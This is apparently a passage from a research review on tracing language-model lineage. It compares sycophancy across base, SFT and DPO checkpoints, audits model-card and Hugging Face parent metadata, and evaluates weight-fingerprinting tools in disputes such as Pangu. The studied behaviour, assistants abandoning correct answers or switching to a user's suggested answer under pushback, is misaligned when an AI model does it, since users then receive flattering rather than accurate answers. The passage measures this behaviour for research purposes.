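The push is the amount by which the claim reduces this gap. The model can switch to x only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose a base model has a gap of 1 and a claim pushes it by 1.5, while its assistant version has a gap of 6 and the same claim pushes it by 3. Only the base model changes its answer, even though the claim pushed the assistant twice as much. A study that counted changed answers would conclude that post-training had made the model less sycophantic.

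The real models behaved similarly. Post-training increased the preferred answer's lead by a factor of 2 to 20, depending on the lineage and dataset, so the finished models often changed their answers less. But claims influenced every base model, and the relative influence of different claims was much the same in base models and their descendants. For example, a professor's statement had more influence than one from a stranger who was usually wrong. In 196 of 200 such comparisons, the same claim had more influence in both the base and finished models.

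Some of this influence may have little to do with deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, but it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. In the base models, a professor's statement or the user's own opinion had only slightly more effect than this mention. Base models favor an option that the prompt has named, and favor it somewhat more when a credible person endorses it, so saying that they "defer to users" overstates the findings.

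The result was different when the user pushed back with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The base models mostly kept their correct answers, abandoning at most 20% at nearly every level of certainty. The finished models abandoned more than half of their low-certainty answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-certainty ones. SFT seems to be enough to produce this behavior. Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than the later checkpoints in its lineage, and DPO reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate grew at each stage from SFT to the finished model.

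When the user's reply named another answer, the post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence changed only 12% to 52% of their answers when it appeared before the question. Most of the models switched from high-confidence answers almost as often as from low-confidence ones, although Qwen2.5 Instruct switched less often when its confidence was higher.

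The pushback results cover only the base models of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Yao and colleagues excluded OLMo 2's base model because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. They say the reaction to a claim comes from pre-training, but they tested released base models and no earlier checkpoints, so it is safer to conclude that the reaction was already present in those models.

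Evidence from inside the models also suggests that the two behaviors differ. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) searched three finished assistants for the attention heads (components that move information between parts of a text) that carry a user's stated opinion to the point where the model answers. Disabling those heads greatly reduced sycophancy and left accuracy largely intact. The same heads were active when the user proposed a different answer in a second message, but the response to "Are you sure?" relied on other heads. This suggests that the behaviors divide by whether the user names an answer or only doubts one, whereas Yao and colleagues divide them by whether the model has already answered. Chen, Ying and colleagues tested no base models, so their results don't show when either mechanism arose.

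### Average sycophancy and the questions that trigger it

Two models can be equally sycophantic on average and give in on different questions. For this reason, Huang and Cai also asked how well an earlier checkpoint predicts which questions will make the finished model yield. They first predicted the finished model's pattern from how the earlier checkpoint behaved without pressure. Then they added its responses to pressure and calculated

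I = 1 − (error with both) / (error without the pressure responses).

A value of 0 means that the earlier checkpoint's responses to pressure don't improve the prediction, and 1 means that they make it perfect. For Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the released base scores 0.09, Instruct SFT 0.53 and Instruct DPO 0.92. The base model already gives in to pressure often, but its responses are little help in predicting where the finished model will give in.

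DPO therefore looks important in a study of individual questions but not in a study of averages. This fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that DPO barely changes Olmo 3's opinion score. But DPO doesn't always create most of the pattern, even when its value is high. For Olmo 3 7B Think, the SFT checkpoint already scores 0.89, and DPO raises this only to 0.91.

Models from the same base can also behave very differently. Hermes 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base. In the peanut example, an opposing opinion raised Hermes 3's flip rate from 12% to 94% and Meta's from 49% to 60%. A safety team choosing questions for an audit would learn more from an earlier checkpoint of the same model than from a sibling. For Tülu 3 70B, 90% of the questions selected with its DPO checkpoint were among those on which the finished model was most sensitive to pressure, compared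 with 50% of those selected with a sibling model.

### Labels, definitions and models

Few of the disagreements come from labels alone.

| Disagreement | Main source |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's base models agreed with users, but OpenAI's did not | Models; both sides used the same test, and "pretrained" was correct |
| Post-training raised or lowered deference in Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Labels; the answer depends on whether the starting point includes mid-training |
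| Olmo 3's sycophancy came from pre-training or from mid-training | Labels; the released base includes both stages |
| Instruct training raised or lowered capitulation in Olmo 3 7B | Definitions; one test uses factual claims and the other moral accounts |
| DPO matters little or a great deal | Definitions; one measure is an average and the other a pattern across questions |
| Sycophancy rises in mid-training, in SFT or before the first published checkpoint | Models; Olmo 3, Apertus and K2-Horizon differ |

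Yao and colleagues found little capitulation to pushback in base models, while Huang and Cai found that capitulation usually appears before post-training. This disagreement has several causes. In Olmo 3 7B, Huang and Cai's average for challenges that name no alternative rose from −0.03 to 0.17 between steps 2,000 and 4,000 of mid-training, so a test of the released base model would include any effect of mid-training.

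But the studies also differed in how they pressured the models and whose answers the models had to defend. Huang and Cai's average includes insults such as "Your answer is so stupid", while "Are you sure?" alone had almost no more effect on Olmo 3 7B than a neutral remark. Huang and Cai's models had to defend verdicts that the researchers had written, while Yao and colleagues' models defended their own correct answers. Running both tests on Olmo 3 7B at the end of pre-training, at the released base and after SFT would show how much of the disagreement comes from the checkpoints.

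## What model cards and lineage metadata record

To compare the same training stage across models, researchers have to find out how developers made each checkpoint. For an open model, they usually start with the model card, a document published alongside the weights. On Hugging Face, a card can name the model's parent in a form that software can read, and the site builds family trees from these entries. Most models there have no such entry. Even a complete tree would leave out facts researchers need, such as whether a base checkpoint comes before or after mid-training.

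### The original model card

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- to two-page record for every released model. Their main concern was fairness, so much of the card covers how well a model works for different groups of people. Only two of its nine sections directly concern lineage. "Model Details" covers the model's developer, date, type, training algorithms and version, including how that version differs from earlier ones. "Training Data" describes the data or, if they are proprietary, at least their distribution over relevant groups.

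A third section, "Intended Use", is where developers are supposed to mention technology that readers might easily confuse with the model. A developer could warn there that an assistant and a later base model have almost the same name, as OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and davinci-002 do.

No section includes a prompt to name the parent model. One of the example cards describes a program that detects smiles in photographs, which was "pretrained for face recognition then fine-tuned." The card doesn't identify the face-recognition model, and the only training dataset it lists is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The detector's "smiling" predictions were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Without knowing which face-recognition model was used, a reader can't check whether these errors came from pretraining or fine-tuning.

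The other example card covers two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers should update the card with every release. Their design thus allows for one product name covering several models, but not for long chains of models trained from other models.

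Such chains are now common among language models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) measured how many steps separate models on Hugging Face from the original model they descend from. More than 96% of computer-vision models were one step away, compared with 55% of language models. Over 5% of language models were at least five steps away.

### The base_model field and the model tree

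Hugging Face adopted the model card and added a header that software can read. A documentation page, Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, explains how a model gets its place in a family tree:

1. The uploader enters the parent's repository name in the header, in a field called base_model. For a merge, which combines the weights of several models, the uploader lists all the parents.
2. Hugging Face infers how the model relates to its parent, or the uploader states this in a second field, base_model_relation. The documentation lists four types: fine-tune, adapter (a small set of extra weights trained on top of the parent), merge, and quantized (a copy that stores the weights less precisely).
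3. The model's page then displays the parent, and users can search for other models with the same parent.

Repeating these steps for each ancestor produces the model tree. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied such trees using data on 1.86 million models. The tree that includes IBM's Granite 3.1 connects 147 models.

In this system, "base model" means "parent model". The documentation's example entry is zephyr-7b-beta, a finished chat assistant. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 Think DPO* uses the term in two senses. Its base_model field lists Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT, a reasoning model that has already been through SFT, while the "Base Model" row in a table further down refers to the released base. A program that collected "base models" from the field would include the SFT checkpoint.

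In May 2026 Hugging Face added a third use with a "Base only" filter, which hides every fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized copy and leaves what the company calls "the original base models". Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT appears in the base_model field as another model's base, but the filter should hide it because it is itself a fine-tune. The filter probably relies on uploaders' entries, in which case it will show any fine-tuned model whose uploader left the field empty.

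The tree also leaves out much of what happened during training. The relation "fine-tune" covers SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, so the three post-training steps behind Olmo 3 Think would all look the same. The card's list of datasets can help tell them apart. For example, the DPO checkpoint's card names Dolci-Think-DPO-7B. The four relation types also aren't used consistently. The data published with *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas*, which run to March 2025, contain 11 different values in the relation field.

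The base_model field takes a repository name without a revision, which is a more serious gap for research on the origin of traits. According to the card for the released base of Olmo 3 7B, Ai2 stores checkpoints from pre-training, mid-training and long-context extension in a single repository, as revisions whose names begin with stage1, stage2 and stage3. A model trained from the end-of-pre-training checkpoint would therefore have the same base_model entry as one trained from the released base. The apparent effect of post-training on Olmo 3's deference changed sign between these two starting points.

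Tables written for human readers can also mislead. Ai2's model cards list the family's checkpoints in columns, and the Olmo 3 7B Instruct column has the SFT checkpoint directly below the base model. According to Ettinger and colleagues, Instruct SFT started from Think SFT, so someone who read the column as a lineage would miss the Think SFT training stage.

Ai2's collection page *olmo 3 post training* comes closer to a full lineage. It lists models in order, each followed by the datasets used to train it. According to one note, Ai2 filtered the SFT data for the 32B Think model slightly more than for the 7B. A comparison of those two SFT checkpoints therefore varies both size and data, but neither the names nor the base_model field would show the difference in data.

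### How many models state their parent

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that the base_model field is optional and that Hugging Face doesn't verify it. The site had 2.9 million model repositories by July 2026. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models specified a parent. Librarian Bots' *Base model explorer* gives an undated count of 336,632 models with base-model information out of about 887,000, or 38%.

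Horwitz and colleagues also estimate that over 60% of their "Model Atlas", a graph of all public models and the links between them, is unknown. Bin Adil and Aamir report this estimate as more than 60% of models having no documented parentage. Neither figure measures only missing records, because a model trained from scratch has no parent and its developer correctly leaves the parent field blank. Readers can't tell from a blank field whether the model has no parent or the uploader didn't name one.

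When a card does mention an ancestor, it is often the wrong one for studying a training stage. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) describes an analysis of more than 800,000 models:

| Group | Approximate number of models |
|---|---|
| All models examined | 800,000 |
| No model card | 290,000 |
| A card without useful information about the model's ancestry | 180,000 |
| A card with useful information | 330,000 |
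| A card that names the actual parent | Fewer than 165,000 |

The researchers used Llama 3 to read the cards and estimated the last figure by checking 500 cards by hand. At most about one model in five had a card that named its parent. The other informative cards often named only the root of the tree. For Olmo 3 Think DPO, such a card would name the released base but omit the SFT checkpoint in between, so a reader would attribute all of SFT's effects to DPO.

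A card's text and its metadata can sometimes be checked against each other. Podstawski (2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, tested 2,055 links between a model and its recorded base model. A simple program that searched each card's text for model names found the recorded base model 54.3% of the time, nearly always as the first name mentioned. The test included only models with a recorded base, so the share would presumably be lower across the whole site.

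A correct entry can also point to a model that has since been deleted. Horwitz and colleagues identified 33,870 models that others had built on, and 1,612 of them no longer existed on the site. Deleting one image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, left 3,038 broken references. The entry still gives the parent's name, but nobody can load the parent from that repository to test whether it already had the trait in question.

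Records of the training data are also incomplete. In their 2024 study of model names, Ajibode and colleagues found that only 15.6% of repositories included any information about the training dataset. Only 17% of the modified models had names that mentioned how they were made, such as by fine-tuning or quantization. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, in a sample of about 98,000 models, datasets were listed for 39% and training settings for 25%. A bill of materials is a list of a product's components, and several standards bodies have extended the idea from software to AI models.

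The same study reports 0% for both "information about training" and intended use. Many model cards describe intended use, so the zeros probably mean that the software didn't extract these fields. The dataset figures are more believable, but they only show whether a card lists any dataset. A card that names the SFT data and omits the mid-training mix would count as complete, as would the smile detector's card.

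### Recovering missing records

Researchers can infer some of the missing information from other files. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) covers 317,133 language models on Hugging Face as of January 2025. Over half had no license or no stated method of modification. Each model came with a configuration file, which software needs in order to rebuild the network before loading its weights.

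That file often has a field for the model from which training started. Combined with the base_model field, it gave the researchers a candidate parent for 93% of the models. But many of the entries were folders on the uploader's own computer, which mean nothing to anyone else. For example, the entry for a compressed version of bloomz-560m was the temporary folder /tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x. After discarding entries that didn't match a public model in their data, the researchers had 150,951 parent-child pairs. Since a merged model can appear in several pairs, fewer than half of the models had a usable parent.

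To fill in other fields, the researchers trained classifiers on models with known metadata. The classifiers used the repository's tags and the names, but not the values, of the settings in each configuration file. They predicted a model's task with 91.3% accuracy and its architecture with 97.7%. The architecture predictions are less useful because every configuration file in the study already stated the architecture.

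The method also predicted how each model had been made from its parent. This roughly quadrupled the number of chains in which every step had a label, from 31,795 to 131,788. The abstract calls this a 75.9% expansion, but that figure is the share of the final chains that had been incomplete before. The classifier's training labels came partly from the same configuration files and tags that it used for its predictions, so it may be less accurate on models whose files contain no such clues.

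These chains can't show which post-training stage produced a trait. The researchers counted "sft", "dpo", "rlhf", "instruct" and "chat" all as signs of fine-tuning, so SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning would appear as three identical steps. Each model also got only one label. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B-bnb-4bit counted as quantized because "4bit" came last in its name, although the name also includes "Distill", which refers to training on another model's outputs.

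Better classifiers might not solve this, because the files may not contain the necessary information. In 31.4% of the pairs, parent and child had exactly the same configuration settings. An SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint trained from it have the same architecture, so their settings could easily be identical.

Horwitz and colleagues doubt that stricter documentation rules would help. Such rules would do nothing for the millions of models already online, and the researchers expect attempts to force uploaders to document their models to fail. They compare this with code documentation, which is widely recommended but rarely written. Their prediction is reasonable for a site with millions of volunteers, but less convincing for a research paper that compares five checkpoints, because its authors have already chosen each one and reviewers can ask what it is.

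### What closed developers disclose

Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card should not require companies to reveal "proprietary training techniques", and that a non-disclosure agreement might cover the training data. They expected companies to share less than academic groups. A card's accuracy would depend on the integrity of whoever wrote it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures what large developers publicly disclose. One criterion in its first edition, in 2023, was whether a developer had disclosed all the stages of a model's development. In the 2025 edition the average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, although the criteria had changed. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. These totals combine many kinds of disclosure, so a high score doesn't guarantee that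 a company has described a particular checkpoint's lineage.

European law requires developers to document more but not to publish it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a model documentation form. Developers who use it name any earlier general-purpose model that theirs modifies and describe the main stages of training. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request the form, and companies that build on the model receive part of it, but outside researchers can't use it to identify a checkpoint or judge how well companies comply. Researchers can compare training stages most easily on open-source models, but the law exempts most of these from the documentation unless they pose systemic risks.

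Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason for withholding a dataset than for withholding the name of a training stage. OpenAI settled whether text-davinci-002 had gone through RLHF by naming the training method in its model index, without publishing any training examples. The company's o3-mini system card likewise distinguished a near-final checkpoint from the launched one without describing how they differed.

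The secrecy argument is stronger for recent recipes that use several specialist models to train the final one, because the order of the steps may itself be valuable to a competitor. A developer could still disclose whether a checkpoint came before or after safety training, or whether its "base" was trained on conversations, without revealing the rest of the recipe.

### A minimal record for research papers

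The misreadings described so far suggest that a paper should report six facts about each checkpoint. Reporting some of them is already standard advice for people who publish models. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a course page, tells students who release an adapter to document the "exact base model/revision and chat template". A paper about the origin of a trait should also report the training stages and the data.

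The example in the table is a checkpoint from the reinforcement learning run of Olmo 3 7B Think. Ai2 uses it on the model card to show how to load a particular revision. The prompt template entry is hypothetical because the template depends on the experiment.

| Field | Entry for the example | Past mistake or confusion it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Repository and revision, or dated snapshot | allenai/Olmo-3-7B-Think, revision step_1375 | Treating GPT-4 in March and June 2023 as one model |
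| Parent model | Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO | Using davinci as the base of text-davinci-002 |
| Stages completed, in order | Pre-training, mid-training, long-context extension, Think SFT, DPO, RLVR up to step 1,375 | Crediting RLHF with text-davinci-002's mode collapse |
| Instruction or synthetic data before SFT | Yes; mid-training included about 6% instruction data and 8% thinking traces | Assuming that a base model's refusals came from ordinary web text |
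| Prompt template | The repository's chat template, without a system prompt | Reporting a gain of 45 points for reinforcement learning when most of it came from the prompt |
| Reference policy, if any | Most likely Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO | Taking a small divergence from the SFT checkpoint for a small change from the base |

The revision in the first row would be more precise with a commit identifier, because Ai2 stores step_1375 as a branch, which the repository's owner can move to a different commit. The last entry is uncertain because Ettinger and colleagues mention "the reference policy" without naming its checkpoint. Marking it as uncertain is better than guessing, since readers can then decide whether the uncertainty matters for the result.

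The fields work best together. Someone who relied on the repository name alone could have replaced Qwen2.5-14B with Qwen3-14B without knowing that they had switched from a base model to an assistant. The list of stages would have shown the difference. Likewise, if Yang and colleagues had listed mid-training among the stages of Olmo 3's released base, readers would have known that their sycophancy study couldn't separate mid-training from pre-training.

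Some entries will have to be "not disclosed", but these are still useful. Writing "not disclosed" for the stages of text-davinci-002 would have made it harder for Janus and many others to assume RLHF without noticing, even though it wouldn't have revealed the real method. The same entry for Qwen 1.5's pre-training data would have limited the conclusion about refusals from the start. Writing "not disclosed" also avoids the ambiguity of a blank base_model field on Hugging Face, which can mean two different things.

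Completing all six fields would not have prevented some other past errors. The fields don't cover whether test problems leaked into the pre-training data, as probably happened with Qwen2.5. They also don't cover which models wrote a checkpoint's training examples, and text-davinci-002's mode collapse may have come from such models. A paper could add both facts if the developer had published them, but a record of every influence on a model would be too long for anyone to complete.

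The lineage record also can't settle disagreements with other causes, such as those that came from different definitions of sycophancy. Researchers would still need to describe their tests and, where they can afford it, repeat training with different random seeds.

The audits described here counted repositories rather than papers, so it is hard to say how often alignment papers already report these six facts. A useful audit would sample papers that attribute a trait to a training stage and check whether a reader could fill in each field from the paper alone. It would need to count "not disclosed" separately from a blank, because only a blank means the authors left something out.

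## Checking a stated lineage against the weights

An uploader can easily leave the parent field blank or enter the wrong parent. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, mention causes that involve no bad faith, such as a mistaken entry or a third party re-uploading someone else's model. They also describe a customer who pays a vendor to fine-tune a particular model, gets only API access, and can't see which model the vendor started from.

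Some claims about lineage are false. Bin Adil and Aamir cite three disputes as their reason for building modelDNA, a tool that compares models' weights. In June 2024 critics showed that the makers of Llama3-V had substantially copied MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In September 2024 the promoters of Reflection-70B presented it as a breakthrough fine-tune. Outsiders then compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims didn't hold up. The third dispute, over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, shows how hard it can be to interpret a similarity score.

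### The Pangu dispute

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE on June 30, 2025. It is a mixture-of-experts model, a network with many specialized parts of which only a few process each token. On July 4, a group called HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) on GitHub. The paper argues that Huawei had "upcycled" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training its model from scratch. Upcycling means expanding an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and continuing to train it.

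Their test uses the query, key, value and output attention matrices in each layer. They calculated the standard deviation of each matrix's weights, which gives four curves across the model's layers. To compare two models, they rescaled the curves, stretched the shorter ones if the models had different numbers of layers, and correlated them. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family between 0.4 and 0.9.

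Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, saying it had developed Pangu independently and had not continued the training of another company's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*. Alibaba did not immediately comment, and Reuters could not find out who was behind HonestAGI. TMTPost reported that the accusers also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code. Huawei acknowledged that some basic components drew on open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is weak evidence about the weights, because a developer can use Alibaba's code to train a new model from random weights.

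The correlation is also weaker evidence than it first appeared. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) calculated the same statistic for 27 pairs of models from different developers. Fifteen pairs scored above 0.7, and five of those scored above 0.927. Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B had the highest score, 0.956. Pangu's score was therefore less unusual than the range of 0.3 to 0.7 had made it look.

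The statistic still works well in many cases. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, report that it reached 99.6% accuracy on LeaFBench, a benchmark for recognizing related models. In the tests by Chen, Shang and Liu, every known derivative scored at least 0.997 against its relative. Pangu scores well below that, but those derivatives kept their parents' architecture and went through far less additional training than the 13 trillion tokens Huawei reported for Pangu. A fair comparison would need scores from many upcycled models. Yoon and colleagues showed similar curves for one documented case of upcycling, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, but gave no correlation. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu among "models of unclear origin".

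### Comparing weights at the same positions

A more direct test compares individual weights. modelDNA does this without downloading either model in full:

1. It reads the index at the start of each file, which lists the weight matrices and where they are stored.
2. From each large matrix it samples 32 blocks of 16,384 weights. The positions depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so two models with the same shapes yield samples from the same positions.
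3. It calculates the cosine similarity of the two samples a and b, which is Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²).
4. It combines the result with three other signals, including curves like those in the Pangu dispute, and estimates the probability that the models are related. The output also shows how unrelated pairs score. A probability of at least 0.90 counts as a match, and one between 0.50 and 0.90 as unresolved.

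For a model with 7 billion weights, this takes about two minutes and 100 to 300 megabytes of data, compared with 15 gigabytes for the whole model.

The test works because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so the cosine between parent and child stays near 1. Weights from separate random starting points aren't expected to match at any position, so the products aᵢbᵢ mostly cancel out when summed. For n unrelated weights centered on zero, the cosine typically differs from 0 by about 1/√n, or 0.0014 for one matrix sample. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B had a cosine of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

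Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 models whose developers had documented their parentage. For the 13 that counted toward the score, the tool always ranked the correct parent first among eight candidates. It produced no false matches in 107 comparisons between different families. The lowest probability it gave a true parent was 0.94, and the highest it gave an unrelated model was 0.66.

The benchmark is small, as its developers acknowledge. A tool with a false-match rate of 2.8% would still have about a 5% chance of making no false matches in 107 independent comparisons. A tool that missed one true parent in five would have about the same chance of finding all 13. The real comparisons reused the same few models, so they provide less evidence than independent ones would.

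The benchmark also left out the comparisons that matter most for checkpoint names. Zephyr 7B comes from version 0.1 of Mistral 7B, but the false-match test did not include version 0.3 as a wrong answer, because the two versions are related. When two candidates from one family score almost equally, modelDNA reports a tie. A researcher trying to tell a released base from the end-of-pre-training checkpoint could easily get a tie.

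One of the two unscored models was SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. modelDNA found no match because it does not yet align models of different depths. A "no match" result therefore does not prove that a model was trained from scratch.

The same samples can show how much each parent contributed to a merged model. In most merges, each weight is roughly a weighted sum of the parents' weights at that position, so the proportions can be estimated from the sampled weights. For Monarch-7B, whose creator had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, Bin Adil and Aamir recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The method requires the right list of candidate parents. When they tested a descendant of Monarch-7B against its grandparents but left out its actual parent, the calculation assigned 44% to one grandparent.

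### Rebuilding a family tree from likelihoods

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models came first. Ogawa and colleagues developed TRACE, which estimates the direction without access to weights, using only the log-likelihoods that each model assigns to given text. Fine-tuning raises the likelihood of the training examples, and a child model should inherit much of that increase from its parent.

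The method starts with a set of examples for each task used somewhere in the family. For every pair of models f and m, it calculates the average change in log-likelihood per token from f to m on each task. If f is the parent of m, only the task used in the last round of fine-tuning should show a large increase. The score for f as the parent is

s = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|),

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest changes and δ_min is the lowest.

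Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on mathematics and then on translation. Compared with its parent, the mathematics model, the final model improves by 0.5 on translation and stays the same on mathematics, for a score of 0.5. Compared with its grandparent, it improves by 0.8 on mathematics and 0.5 on translation, for a score of 0.3. If the final model is treated as the parent of the mathematics model, translation falls by 0.5 and the score is −0.5. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

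Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models each, starting from two Llama models and one Qwen model, all with 3 to 8 billion weights. The table shows the share of models for which each method found the correct parent. TRACE-Edge is the method described above, and TRACE-Set is a variant that first estimates which tasks each model has learned.

| Method | With the training examples | With new examples of the same kind |
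|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Edge | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| TRACE-Set | 83.7% | 50.0% |
| Similarity of the models' outputs | 62.0% | 50.7% |
| Assigning every model to the root | 31.7% | 31.7% |

With new examples, TRACE-Edge had only a small advantage over output similarity. In the trees built from Llama 3.1 8B, it found 23.3% of the parents, fewer than the 33.3% found by naming the root as every model's parent. Weights are much more informative when they are available. A comparison based on weight distances recovered every link in all 25 trees, but not the direction of the links.

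The main results also assume that the investigator knows the root and all the fine-tuning tasks, that no intermediate model is missing, and that no models were merged. Each step was SFT on a single task, whereas a real SFT stage mixes many tasks and its data may overlap with earlier stages. Olmo 3's mid-training, for example, already included examples from a fine-tuning set, so a high likelihood on those examples would not show that a model had been through SFT. The experiments included no DPO or reinforcement learning. The method also can't be used on an API that returns no token probabilities, such as the one for GPT-6 Astra.

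Heavy fine-tuning can hide a model's origin from tests that use only its outputs. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tried to trace sets of images from image generators to the base models behind them. It found the right base model for 551 of 576 sets from merges and lightly modified models, but for only 1 of 360 sets from models with heavy style fine-tuning.

### Data, training methods and evasion

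A match between weights reveals little about training data. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two random starting points and two datasets. Models with the same starting point matched even when their data differed, while those that shared only a dataset showed no significant match. Two base models built from the same checkpoint with different mid-training data would therefore both match that checkpoint. A match also doesn't prove that one model came from the other, since both may have started from the same random weights.

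Chen, Shang and Liu looked for finer differences with a measure they call subspace alignment. It compares the main directions in two models' weight matrices, focusing on those that agree least. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and more training generally lowered the score. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.976 against a version fine-tuned on 10% of a small instruction dataset and 0.889 against one fine-tuned on all of it.

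The score doesn't identify the training method, however. Measured against the Llama 3.1 base, Tülu 3's SFT and DPO checkpoints both scored 0.783, and the final model scored 0.787. Two DPO models derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0.957 and 0.992. That difference is larger than the one between two models trained with different reinforcement learning and fine-tuning methods. Compressing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits lowered its score to 0.357 without any training.

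The study also seems to contain a naming mistake. It lists Qwen3-4B and its Instruct version (score 0.208) under "standard instruction tuning", next to the base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B (0.823). But in the Qwen3 family the plain name refers to a post-trained model, so the first score compares two assistants and can't show how far instruction tuning moved a model from its base.

Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, leaves no link between the two sets of weights. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned from DeepSeek-R1, but on the coarser measure used by Chen, Shang and Liu, it scores 0.999 against Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it started from. A weight comparison would correctly identify the Qwen parent but miss the teacher. If the model had picked up a trait from R1's answers, a lineage based on weights would not show where the trait came from.

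Deliberate evasion can defeat some of the tests. An owner can reorder a network's internal channels consistently without changing its outputs, and a comparison of fixed positions then no longer lines up. Zhang and Goldstein's method searches for the reordering that best aligns the two models' token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. It then estimates the probability that unrelated models would align as well by chance:

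p ≈ n! × exp(−c²/2).

Here n is the number of channels and c, which can be at most n, measures the alignment. The factor n! corrects for the number of possible reorderings. In one test, the researchers replaced the tokenizer and embeddings of a Qwen2.5 model with 896 channels and then trained it. The alignment was 94.5 after 1.6 billion tokens, too low to be significant, but reached 325.9 after 12 billion, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. The method may still miss more complicated transformations, and Bin Adil and Aamir do not claim it can catch someone who can afford large-scale retraining.

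### Which ambiguities a fingerprint resolves

A fingerprint, a set of measurements that identifies a model's relatives, is most useful when "base" means the parent model and much less useful for questions about training stages.

| Label | Question | Can a fingerprint answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| "base" | Which model was this one trained from? | Usually the family; the exact parent if it is available and differs enough from the other candidates |
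| "base" | Did the base go through mid-training, and on what data? | No, unless checkpoints from before and after are available, and even then not the data |
| "instruct" | Does the assistant descend from the stated base? | Usually, if both sets of weights are available |
| "instruct" | Did its training include SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning? | Not reliably |
| "reference model" | Is the stated reference related to the policy? | Usually, if both sets of weights are available |
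| "reference model" | Which checkpoint did training measure divergence from, and did it change? | No |

Olmo 3 is well suited to the second question because Ai2 published checkpoints from each stage of base training. A researcher could compare a fine-tuned model with both the checkpoint from the end of pre-training and the released base. If the released base was clearly closer, it would be the more likely parent. The modelDNA benchmark didn't test candidate parents this similar to each other, so the researcher would first need to try the method on models with a known parent.

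A fingerprint could reveal that a stated reference model is unrelated to the policy. It would help less with the problem Lambert and colleagues found in RewardBench, where a similar but incorrect reference model reduced accuracy to roughly chance. Both candidates would match the policy, so the developer would still have to state which one it used.

The same limit would have applied to text-davinci-002. With access to the weights, outsiders could probably have found that its parent was code-davinci-002 rather than davinci. They would still have needed OpenAI's model index to learn that the company had trained the model with FeedME, not PPO.
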